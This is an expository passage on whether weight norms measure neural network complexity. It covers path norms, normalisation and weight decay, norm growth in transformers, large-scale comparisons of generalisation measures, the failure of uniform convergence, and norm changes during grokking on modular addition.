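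According to Ledent and colleagues, another low-rank bound from 2025, by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, contains a constant, probably at least 11, raised to the power L. Ledent and colleagues' bound has no such factor, but they acknowledge that it is also uninformative for large networks unless one optimises it aggressively. Their bound also requires low-rank weights, whereas most of the evidence from trained networks concerns low-rank activations (the outputs of the layers).

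Low rank also gives the weight norm a clearer meaning in one special case. A deep linear network has no activation functions, so its L matrices multiply out to a single matrix A. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem that the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given A is

L·Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of A. As L grows, σᵢ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero σᵢ, so the sum approaches the rank. With ten layers, a rank-one A whose singular value is 100 needs a sum of squares of only 25, while a 10 × 10 identity matrix needs 100. So the minimum reflects rank more than size, although a trained network is at this minimum only if something, such as weight decay, has driven it there.

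### Rescaling layers and units

Suppose each layer of a two-layer ReLU network has a Frobenius norm of 1. Multiplying the first layer by 10 makes the hidden units' outputs ten times as large, and dividing the second layer by 10 cancels that increase, so the network computes the same function. The sum of squared norms, however, rises from 2 to 100.01.

Gradient descent does not undo such an imbalance by itself. The loss stays constant along this rescaling, so the gradient has no component in that direction. With infinitely small steps and no weight decay, the squared norms of the two layers therefore change by equal amounts. If training starts with layer norms of 10 and 0.1, the squared norms still differ by about 100 at the end. The imbalance matters less if both norms later become very large.

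Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale two layers against each other without changing the function. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro note that, under such rescaling, the sum of the layers' squared norms is smallest when the two norms are equal, and that it then equals twice their product. The product doesn't change under this rescaling, which is a reason to prefer it to the sum.

Multiplying a single hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the function the same, but it changes the product of the layer norms. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro therefore introduced the path norm. For each path from an input to the output, one multiplies the absolute values of the weights along it, and the ℓ1 path norm is the sum of these products. (Other versions raise each product to a power p before adding, then take the p-th root.) A path through the rescaled unit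 contains one weight ten times larger and one ten times smaller, so its product stays the same.

The next table starts from a network with two inputs and two hidden units. Each input feeds one unit, and all four weights are 1.

| Change | Sum of squared weights | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | ℓ1 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| First layer × 10, second ÷ 10 | 200.02 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
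| One unit: incoming × 10, outgoing ÷ 10 | 102.01 | 10.1 | 10.05 | 2 |
| Both layers × 10 | 400 | 200 | 141 | 200 |

The first three networks compute the same function, and only the path norm is the same for all three. The last network's outputs have the same signs but are 100 times larger, which makes its path norm 100 times larger. The path norm therefore still must be divided by a margin. In their 2017 experiments, Neyshabur and colleagues used the margin that 5% of the training examples fall below, because the smallest margin depends too much on a few extreme examples.

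The path norm comes with a guarantee of its own. If it is at most φ and no input feature exceeds 1 in absolute value, the Rademacher complexity is at most

2^L·φ·√(log(2d)/n),

where d is again the number of features. A very wide network has an enormous number of paths, but there is no need to list them. It is enough to replace every weight with its absolute value, set every input to 1 and read off the output.

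The path norm is also unaffected by a unit with huge incoming weights and no outgoing ones, which would inflate the other measures. But it can still change when the function doesn't. Adding two hidden units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 raises the path norm, even though their outputs cancel.

Reusing a hidden unit instead of copying it does not lower the path norm either. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro prove that a network with a separate copy of a hidden unit for every place that uses it can reach the smallest path norm for its function. Reuse does reduce description length, since a program that calls one subroutine five times is shorter than one with five copies of the code. The path norm therefore solves the rescaling problem but does not measure effective complexity.

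### When normalisation cancels the norm

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights in front of them. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all the incoming weights are ten times larger, the values are 20, 40 and 60, and the result is the same. Batch normalisation does this for each unit across a batch of examples, and weight normalisation divides each unit's weight vector by its own length. (Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, so the cancellation is not quite exact.)

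Weight normalisation divides each hidden weight vector by its norm, so the norm has no effect on the function and a generalisation guarantee should not depend on it. In *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a bound on the generalisation gap of order √(L/n), where L is the depth of the network and n is the number of training examples. The bound assumes smooth activation functions and a limited output layer, and it does not depend on the network's width or the norms of the hidden weights. Their bound on the gradient does depend on those norms, and shrinks as the shortest weight vector gets longer.

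Rescaling the weights w in front of a normalisation layer doesn't change the function, but it does affect training. Multiplying w by 10 makes the gradient a tenth as large, because a change of a given size in w now has a tenth of the effect on the loss. The gradient step is also taken from a vector ten times as long, so it turns the direction of w, which is all that matters for the function, by a hundredth of the angle. In general, a learning rate of η acts like a rate of η/‖w‖², called the effective learning rate.

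Plain gradient descent also makes the norm grow, whatever the network is learning, whether random labels or a simple rule. Rescaling w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem every step makes w longer. If G is the length the gradient would have at a norm of 1, each step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to ‖w‖². If G stays roughly constant, the norm eventually grows as the fourth root of the number of steps.

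Weight decay counteracts it. If λ is the strength of the decay, each step shrinks w by a factor of 1 − ηλ, and the two effects balance when

‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηG²/(2λ).

For η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the norm settles at about 3.2. Raising the learning rate 16-fold doubles this norm. Because the final norm depends heavily on the training settings, comparing it between two runs with different settings reveals little about what either network has learned.

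### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved that for weights whose scale has no effect, training with weight decay is equivalent to training without it at a learning rate that grows exponentially. Their theorem includes momentum, a running average of past gradients, but the argument is shorter without it. One step with weight decay is

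w(t+1) = a·w(t) − η·∇Loss(w(t)), with a = 1 − ηλ.

Now define v(t) = w(t)/a^t, which has the same direction as w(t) and therefore gives the same function. Dividing the equation by a^(t+1) removes the shrinking factor in front of w(t). The gradient at w(t) is a^(−t) times the gradient at v(t), because shorter weights have a larger gradient. The result is

v(t+1) = v(t) − η·a^(−2t−1)·∇Loss(v(t)).

This is gradient descent without weight decay, at a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/a² at every step.

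With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that factor is about 1.0001. After 100,000 steps the learning rate is about 22,000 times its initial value, and the weight norm is 148 times as large as in the run with weight decay, but the two networks give identical outputs at every step. The schedule, which Li and Arora admit looks absurd at first sight, works because the weights grow along with the learning rate, keeping the effective learning rate the same as in the run with weight decay.

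*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) extended the equivalence to runs that combine a growing learning rate with a weight decay that varies over time. Dividing w(t) by c^t, with c between a and 1, moves only part of the weight decay into the learning rate. The choice of c sets how fast the norm grows without affecting the function. Zhang and Louis use this to test measures of generalisation. A measure that depends on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude between two runs with exactly the same test error.

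This equivalence holds only if the scale of all the affected weights has no effect on the function. In most networks, no normalisation follows the output layer, and normalisation layers often have trainable scale factors of their own. Increasing the output layer's weights or these scale factors changes the outputs.

### Norm growth in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain normalisation layers, but in the standard design the scale of some of their weights still matters. For each position in a text, an attention layer computes scores by taking the dot product of that position's query vector with the key vector of every position it can attend to. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average information from those positions. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves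 every score unchanged, but if both sets of weights grow, the scores grow too.

Attention scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 73% and 27%. Doubling both the query and key weights raises the scores to 8 and 4, which changes the shares to 98% and 2%. As the weights grow further, nearly all the attention goes to the highest score, or is split equally among the scores tied for highest.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined this limit, which they call a saturated network. In saved checkpoints of T5, a Google language model, they found that the weight norm grew roughly as the square root of the number of training steps, so a hundredfold increase in steps makes the norm about ten times larger. This is far faster than the logarithmic growth in logistic regression. They also found that the network's internal representations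 grew closer to those of its saturated version. Some attention heads focused on a few positions, while others averaged over many, and this averaging lets a network count.

Saturated networks form a more restricted family than transformers with arbitrary attention shares, and formal languages and automata can describe what they compute. On this view, the growing norm pushed T5 towards a kind of function that is simpler, in the sense of being easier to describe, whereas people usually infer greater complexity from a rising norm. The function also becomes more abrupt, because a small change in two nearly equal scores can move all the attention from one position to another. That makes it more complex by the standard of smoothness that the RKHS norm uses.

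Later work weakened the case that saturation makes transformers much less powerful. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that circuits of fixed depth, built from gates that compare a count with a threshold, can simulate saturated transformers. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar upper limit for transformers with ordinary soft attention when numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. These limits therefore do not show that one kind of network is more powerful than the other.

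Some newer language models, such as OLMo 2 and Qwen3, normalise the queries and keys before computing the attention scores. In these models, larger query and key weights don't make attention sharper; only the trainable scale factors of the normalisation can. A rising norm in the query and key matrices can therefore make attention sharper in one transformer and leave another's function unchanged.

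## Whether norms predict how well trained networks generalise

Networks with different weight norms can compute the same function, so a network's norm does not determine how well it generalises. The norm could still help predict generalisation if trained networks with larger norms usually generalised worse. Researchers have tested this by training many networks and comparing their norms with their performance on new data.

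### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) compares the same image classifiers trained on true labels and on random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted every CIFAR-10 training label in both cases. Without weight decay or data augmentation, its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, about what guessing achieves with ten categories.

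Both runs used the same architecture, training method and learning rate, and random labels took only modestly longer to fit. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted the training labels when random noise replaced the images.

These results rule out some explanations of why the first network generalised. A measure that depends only on the architecture, or only on the training algorithm, has the same value for both networks. The class of functions that these networks can compute also has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, the largest possible value, so a bound based on it is useless for either network. To distinguish the two networks, a measure has to depend on the trained weights or on the data.

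Weight norms meet this requirement, but distinguishing true from random labels is an easy test. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, point out that random labels change the data set artificially. A measure that passes this test may still fail to rank the networks people would train in practice by how well they generalise.

### Comparing thousands of networks

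Jiang and colleagues therefore left the labels unchanged and varied the training. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. This gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached 0.01. Including repeated runs and a second data set, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They computed over 40 measures for each network and compared them with the generalisation gap.

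Their basic score is Kendall's τ, an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. A score of 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a score of −0.5 means that it orders only 25% correctly.

This score can be misleading. If deeper networks have smaller gaps, a measure that reflects only depth will score fairly well, even though it is useless for comparing two networks of the same depth. Jiang and colleagues calculated that such a measure would score 0.36. They added a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over the seven settings. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this version.

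| Measure | All pairs | Controlled score | Changing dropout only | Changing depth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 | −0.91 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 | 0.53 |
| Weight norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

For comparison, ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points gives a controlled score of 0.49. Sharpness, which did best here, measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

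The weight norm ordered about 54% of all pairs correctly, only slightly better than guessing. The spectral bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, was worse than guessing for each of the seven settings. It did worst on depth. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but each extra layer adds another factor to the product.

Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is a counterexample to the inference that a rising norm means worse generalisation. More dropout usually reduces the generalisation gap, but Jiang and colleagues conclude from the negative scores that it probably also makes the norms grow.

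The path norm did much better, with a positive score for all seven settings. However, its score was 0.93 for depth and only 0.05 for the learning rate, so even the controlled average hides large differences between settings.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to judging a measure by its average accuracy. A measure that is always right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth kind has an average accuracy of 90%, but it cannot correctly explain why networks generalise. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, varying the width, depth, learning rate and number of training examples. For each kind of change, they counted how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would rise or fall, and then looked at the worst case.

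They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one kind of change. Most handled changes in the number of training examples well, but all had difficulty with changes in width and depth. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. In the earlier comparison by Jiang and colleagues, norms had done poorly on learning rate changes while sharpness measures had done well, so this advantage may depend on how the networks are trained or scored.

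Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to explain how a norm can appear in a valid bound without affecting the error. If the classes lie far apart, the method returns a short weight vector and the classifier generalises well, so a short vector indicates an easy problem. But lengthening the vector after training would change the bound without changing the error. Because the norm results from the data and the training method, it may no longer accompany good generalisation in a different set of experiments.

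### Bounds that get worse with more data

A generalisation bound should shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether bounds do this on the MNIST digits. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer, using one example per step, until 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10.

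| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | rises by a factor of 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | n | rises by a factor of 10 |
| Bounds based on these norms | at least n^0.68 | rise by a factor of 4.8 |

The bounds divide by √n, where n is the number of training examples, but the norms grow so quickly with n that the bounds still increase. A bound based on the number of weights would shrink with more data. Replacing that number with norms removed the dependence on network size, but made the bounds depend on n in a second way, through the norms themselves.

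The stopping rule makes this result a more serious problem for norm-based theory. In logistic regression, the norm can grow simply because the outputs get larger, but these networks all had to reach the same margin. Added wrong labels explain the growth in the kernel experiments of Belkin and colleagues, but none were added here. The distance from the starting weights also grew under the square loss, which does not push the outputs towards infinity.

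Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the weights grow in a predictable direction, which would let a bound measure their distance from a better reference point than the starting weights. They trained networks from the same starting weights on two separately drawn training sets. The distance between the two trained networks grew with the training set size n in much the same way as their distance from the start, so no single reference point would solve the problem.

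However, the bounds behaved better with larger batches, which may partly explain why Dziugaite and colleagues found that most measures respond correctly to training set size.

### A simple classifier that uniform convergence cannot explain

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, since it requires training and test error to be close for every predictor in a class. They constructed a linear classification problem in which uniform convergence provably fails.

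Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part, z, consists of D independent Gaussian random numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. D must be much larger than n, and the numbers below are for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example to increase its functional margin. Each step adds the example's input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. After training, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of all the yᵢzᵢ.

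- **A new input.** The signal contributes 2nu·2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4 to its functional margin. Its noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise weights and contributes a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1. The classifier is wrong only if this amount is below −4, which happens about four times in 100,000.
- **A training input.** The signal again contributes 4. The noise weights also contain this input's own noise, which contributes zᵢ·zᵢ, or about 32. The margin is therefore about 36.
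- **A training input with its noise reversed.** If −zᵢ replaces zᵢ, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes −32. The margin is about −28, so the classifier gives the wrong label.

Reversing the noise in every training example therefore produces a data set in which the classifier misclassifies every example. Since Gaussian noise is as likely to be −z as z, this reversed set was as likely to be drawn as the training set.

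A uniform convergence guarantee may fail on a small share δ of the possible training sets, but it must hold for all the others. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all training sets, the guarantee holds for both the set and its reversed version. A classifier trained on one of these sets almost always has a test error near 0% and an error of 100% on the reversed set. The guarantee must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1 between the two errors, which makes it useless.

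This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that the training method can produce and that generalise almost perfectly. No norm could therefore save the guarantee by narrowing the class.

The weight norm behaves much as it did on MNIST. The signal weights contribute 4n to the squared norm and the noise weights contribute 32n, so the norm is 6√n and grows with the data. The middle term of the ordinary margin bound, 2BR/(ρ√n), is about 1.9 for every n. The noise weights account for eight ninths of the squared norm but have almost no effect on new inputs.

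Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The data lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point's label indicated its sphere. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned the task, and its test error fell as n^(−0.5). They moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, even with about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training examples. If so, the norm would grow partly because of irregularities in places where new data rarely fall.

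### What the construction leaves open

The theorem applies to two-sided guarantees, which limit how far the training error can be above or below the test error. The error on the reversed data set is much higher than the test error, and a gap in that direction is harmless. The theorem would not apply to a one-sided guarantee, which only prevents the test error from being much higher than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to prove such a guarantee with existing tools. They show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, although usually stated in one-sided form, fail here too.

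The guarantee that Koehler and colleagues proved for linear regression also avoids the problem, because it covers only predictors that fit the given training data exactly. A classifier trained on the original set does not fit the reversed set, so a guarantee of this type would not need to cover that classifier on the reversed set.

Training with weight decay is another case the theorem does not rule out. The construction is also artificial because the problem changes as the training set grows, with a weaker signal and more noise features.

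For classification and regression, a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. This does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, while their construction concerns one algorithm on one distribution. Uniform convergence can therefore be necessary for learnability and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm generalises on a particular distribution.

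### Similar test errors with very different norms

The path norm did best of the norms that Jiang and colleagues compared, and rescaling between layers does not affect it. Zhang and Louis tested whether it is stable under small changes to the training procedure. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They divided the path norm by √n.

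| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few examples | Change as examples are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls in some ranges and rises in others |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of examples. These changes barely affected the test error, although the path norm differed by a factor of about a million. Dividing by √n accounts for a factor of only 22 between the smallest and largest training sets.

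The path norm was just as unreliable as a guide to noisy labels. When Zhang and Louis replaced a growing share of 10,000 training labels with wrong ones, the path norm fell under SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs would lead to opposite conclusions about whether harder data produce larger norms.

Zhang and Louis also tracked the norms after the network had fitted all its training labels. SGD reached this point after about 27 epochs, and the path norm then slowly declined from about 500. Adam, at the same learning rate, took about 114 epochs. Its path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after that point, as were the ordinary weight norm and the distance from the starting weights. Meanwhile, the test error stayed about the same. They think the likely cause of the rise is that larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy loss,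 as in logistic regression. The path norm still rose when divided by the margin.

To compare measures more systematically, they trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. Within each combination of architecture and data set, they paired runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The table gives the typical ratio between the paired runs' values of each measure, converted from their logarithmic scores.

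| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The last figure is so large because the product has one factor per layer. In a 50-layer network, a 3.7-fold difference in each layer is enough to produce it.

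One objection is that the choice of optimiser can change what a network learns, and a good measure should reflect this. Zhang and Louis agree, but argue that a measure should not vary widely when performance stays the same. Their comparison is not conclusive, because two networks with the same test error may still compute functions of different complexity. Their experiment with normalised networks is stronger evidence, because the norms grew by many orders of magnitude while the function stayed exactly the same.

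A measure can also be stable in this test and still be a poor guide to generalisation, as the number of weights is. A PAC-Bayesian measure that combines the weight norm with sharpness changed much less than the path norm when the optimiser changed, but its values were nearly the same for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder.

### A bound based on functions

Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that makes no use of the trained weights. It depends on P, the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights happens to fit all the training labels. If many random networks fit them, the labels suit the architecture. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, and at least 1 − δ′ over the choice of a random function that fits the labels, the error rate ε of that function satisfies

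−ln(1 − ε) < [ ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/δ′) ] / (n − 1).

Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 examples, and both δ and δ′ are 5%. If P is e^(−1000), the error is at most 9.7%. There are 2^10,000 ways to label the examples, so the average probability of a labelling is 2^(−10,000), which is far smaller than e^(−1000). At that average probability, the bound is 50%, which is the actual error rate after training on random labels.

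In the experiments, this bound rose steadily as the share of wrong labels increased, and it ranked the three image data sets in the right order. Zhang and Louis also trained fully connected networks on digits with shuffled pixels. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to such a network, and the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14%. When they shuffled the training and test images independently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53%.

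However, the bound ignores the optimiser and the learning rate, so it cannot explain any difference in generalisation that they cause. Computing P also requires approximating the network as infinitely wide. Such networks do not learn new features from the data, and feature learning can be important in practice. Finally, the bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the labels, and the function that training produces may not be typical of them.

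### The norm of the function and the norm of the weights

A norm computed from a network's outputs also avoids the ambiguity of its weights, since networks that compute the same function have the same outputs. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a function norm by running the network on a fixed set of reference inputs. For each input, they subtract the average of the class scores from every score, because adding a constant to all the scores does not change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 become 3, −1 and −2. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the resulting scores across all inputs.

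They tested measures individually by comparing every pair of networks. A pair is a contradiction if the network with the smaller value has the larger generalisation gap. A measure's score is the percentage of pairs that are contradictions, so 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance.

They also tested complexity together with sharpness. They considered only pairs in which one network is lower on both measures than the other, and counted how often that network has the larger gap. This avoids having to choose a formula for combining the measures. It also leaves out every pair on which the measures disagree, so scores for two measures are not directly comparable with those for one.

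| Network | Weight norm alone | Function norm alone | Weight norm and sharpness | Function norm and sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.0% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 | 18.2% | 24.1% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet | 11.2% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet18, no batch normalisation | 36.4% | 16.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, no batch normalisation | 46.7% | 13.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 41.9% | 29.1% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

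All these networks are image classifiers trained with SGD, and each row is based on 24 to 58 of them. Sharpness here is the average rise in training loss after fairly large random changes to the weights, scaled to the weights' size. When these changes were very small, the combination of weight norm and sharpness did far worse. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, it was wrong 49.5% of the time instead of 3.4%.

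The function norm was more consistent than the weight norm, though the weight norm alone did better for ResNet18 and VGG13 with batch normalisation. Without normalisation, the weight norm alone was nearly useless. The two norms differed most when Cheng and colleagues grouped together the ResNet18 and VGG13 networks, with and without normalisation. Combined with sharpness, the weight norm then gave 29.9% contradictions and the function norm 2.1%. Neither norm worked for WideResNet without batch normalisation, where every combination tested gave at least 27.7% contradictions.

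The function norm also has a weakness, since doubling a network's outputs doubles the norm without changing any predicted label. Cheng and colleagues measured the generalisation gap in loss instead of errors, and larger outputs can raise that gap without adding errors, as in the networks of Soudry and colleagues. Part of the function norm's success may therefore reflect the scale of the outputs.

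### When the weight norm is still useful

In the first three rows of the table, the weight norm orders between 82% and 89% of pairs correctly. The networks in each row have the same architecture, data and optimiser, and all reached a training loss of at most 0.01. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SGD with weight decay keeps the scales of the layers balanced, which would reduce differences in norm that are unrelated to the function the network computes.

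The norm and generalisation may also be correlated because the training settings affect both. With batch normalisation, the final norm depends heavily on the learning rate and the strength of the weight decay. If stronger weight decay shrinks the norm and improves generalisation, the two will be correlated even if the norm has no effect on generalisation. Jiang and colleagues warn about this kind of common cause.

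Weight decay had a small effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy in the experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, although people often take its usefulness as evidence for the norm as a measure of complexity. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 1.6, while random cropping of the images added three to four points. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly.

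Cheng and colleagues distinguish between penalising a quantity during training and using it to compare trained networks. The penalty can help even if the quantity is a poor basis for comparison. Jiang and colleagues' results give an example. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, ranking by the strength of the weight decay scored 0.74, or about 87% of pairs in the right order. Ranking the same networks by weight norm scored 0.12, or about 56%. Weight decay must therefore have improved generalisation largely through something that the final norm does not capture. In networks with normalisation layers, one candidate is weight decay's effect on the effective learning rate.

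## Weight norm as a sign of memorisation or generalisation

Comparisons of finished networks give mixed evidence for the norm as a measure of complexity. Other studies track a single network's norm during training, on tasks where the network first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. In many of these runs, the norm falls sharply at about the time the network starts to generalise. Researchers therefore came to see a falling norm as a sign that the network was switching from memorising to using the rule, and a high norm as a sign that it was still memorising.

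### Grokking on modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 is 7 because the count starts again at 0 after 112. They trained the model on 30% of the 113² (12,769) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues (2022) first described this kind of delayed generalisation and named it grokking.

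A network can fit the training pairs by storing 3,831 separate answers, which takes about 26,000 bits, or by learning to add, which takes a very short program. Measured by description length, its effective complexity drops sharply when it switches from stored answers to the rule. The weight norm would be a convenient sign of this switch if it fell whenever the switch happened, and only then.

Weight decay is a reason to expect the norm to fall. Both solutions bring the training loss close to zero, but Nanda and colleagues concluded that the rule needs smaller weights than the stored answers. Once the loss is near zero, weight decay is the main force acting on the weights, and it pushes the network towards the solution with the smaller norm. Using the same setup, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that the norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and dropped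 below its starting value when the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

### A band of norms that generalise

To study the norm separately from the direction of the weights, Liu and colleagues trained networks while rescaling the weights to a chosen norm after every step, and recorded the training and test loss at each norm. In their simplest problem, a network learned to imitate another network of the same design. As the norm increased, the training loss fell and then stayed near zero (an L shape), while the test loss fell and then rose again (a U shape). At norms above the bottom of the U, many weight settings fit the training data, but most do not generalise. They call the band of norms around the bottom of the U the "Goldilocks zone".

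On this account, a network that starts with too large a norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient is then almost zero, and only weight decay moves the weights. If γ is the rate at which it shrinks them, the norm falls from w₀ to the target w_c in a time of

ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. In the imitation problem, the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. The same relation held for modular addition over about two orders of magnitude. On MNIST it held for weight decay between roughly 0.1 and 1, but with much weaker decay the network generalised sooner than predicted.

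Shrinking alone cannot account for the whole delay on modular addition. At the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1 that both groups used, weight decay by itself would halve the norm in about 700 steps, yet generalisation took about 10,000. Liu and colleagues explain the rest with a toy model of ordinary addition. Once the weights are so small that shrinking them further would raise the training loss, the gradient starts to counteract the decay. The network then stays near this limit while it slowly develops a better internal representation of the numbers, which lets it fit the training data with smaller weights.

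Liu and colleagues also created and removed grokking by changing the norm. Networks trained on MNIST do not normally grok, but they did when trained on only 1,000 images from initial weights several times the usual size. For modular addition, holding a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value made training and test accuracy rise almost together. These interventions are better evidence that the norm has a causal role than seeing the norm and test accuracy change together during training. However, holding the norm at one value does not show whether the network could also have generalised at others.

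### A circuit that forms before the accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained transformer adds. It first represents each number as a set of angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, stored as its sine and cosine. The middle of the network combines the sines and cosines of a and b, using the standard trigonometric identities, to get those of a + b. The last step gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

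Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer all five cosines are 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. For an answer that is too large by one, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2.

They confirmed this by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

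After identifying the circuit, Nanda and colleagues looked for it earlier in training, using two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the circuit develops. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so this removal raises the loss only a little if the network relies on them, but a lot if it relies on the circuit.

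During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the circuit was forming, although the test loss barely moved. The sum of squared weights fell steadily during this period. Both it and the test loss then dropped sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Nanda and colleagues call this last phase "cleanup", because weight decay was removing the memorised answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

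The steepest fall in the norm therefore came after the network had built most of the circuit. Someone who took that fall as the moment of learning would date the learning thousands of epochs too late. The two progress measures give an earlier signal, but they apply only to this task and require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

### Norms at the moment of generalisation

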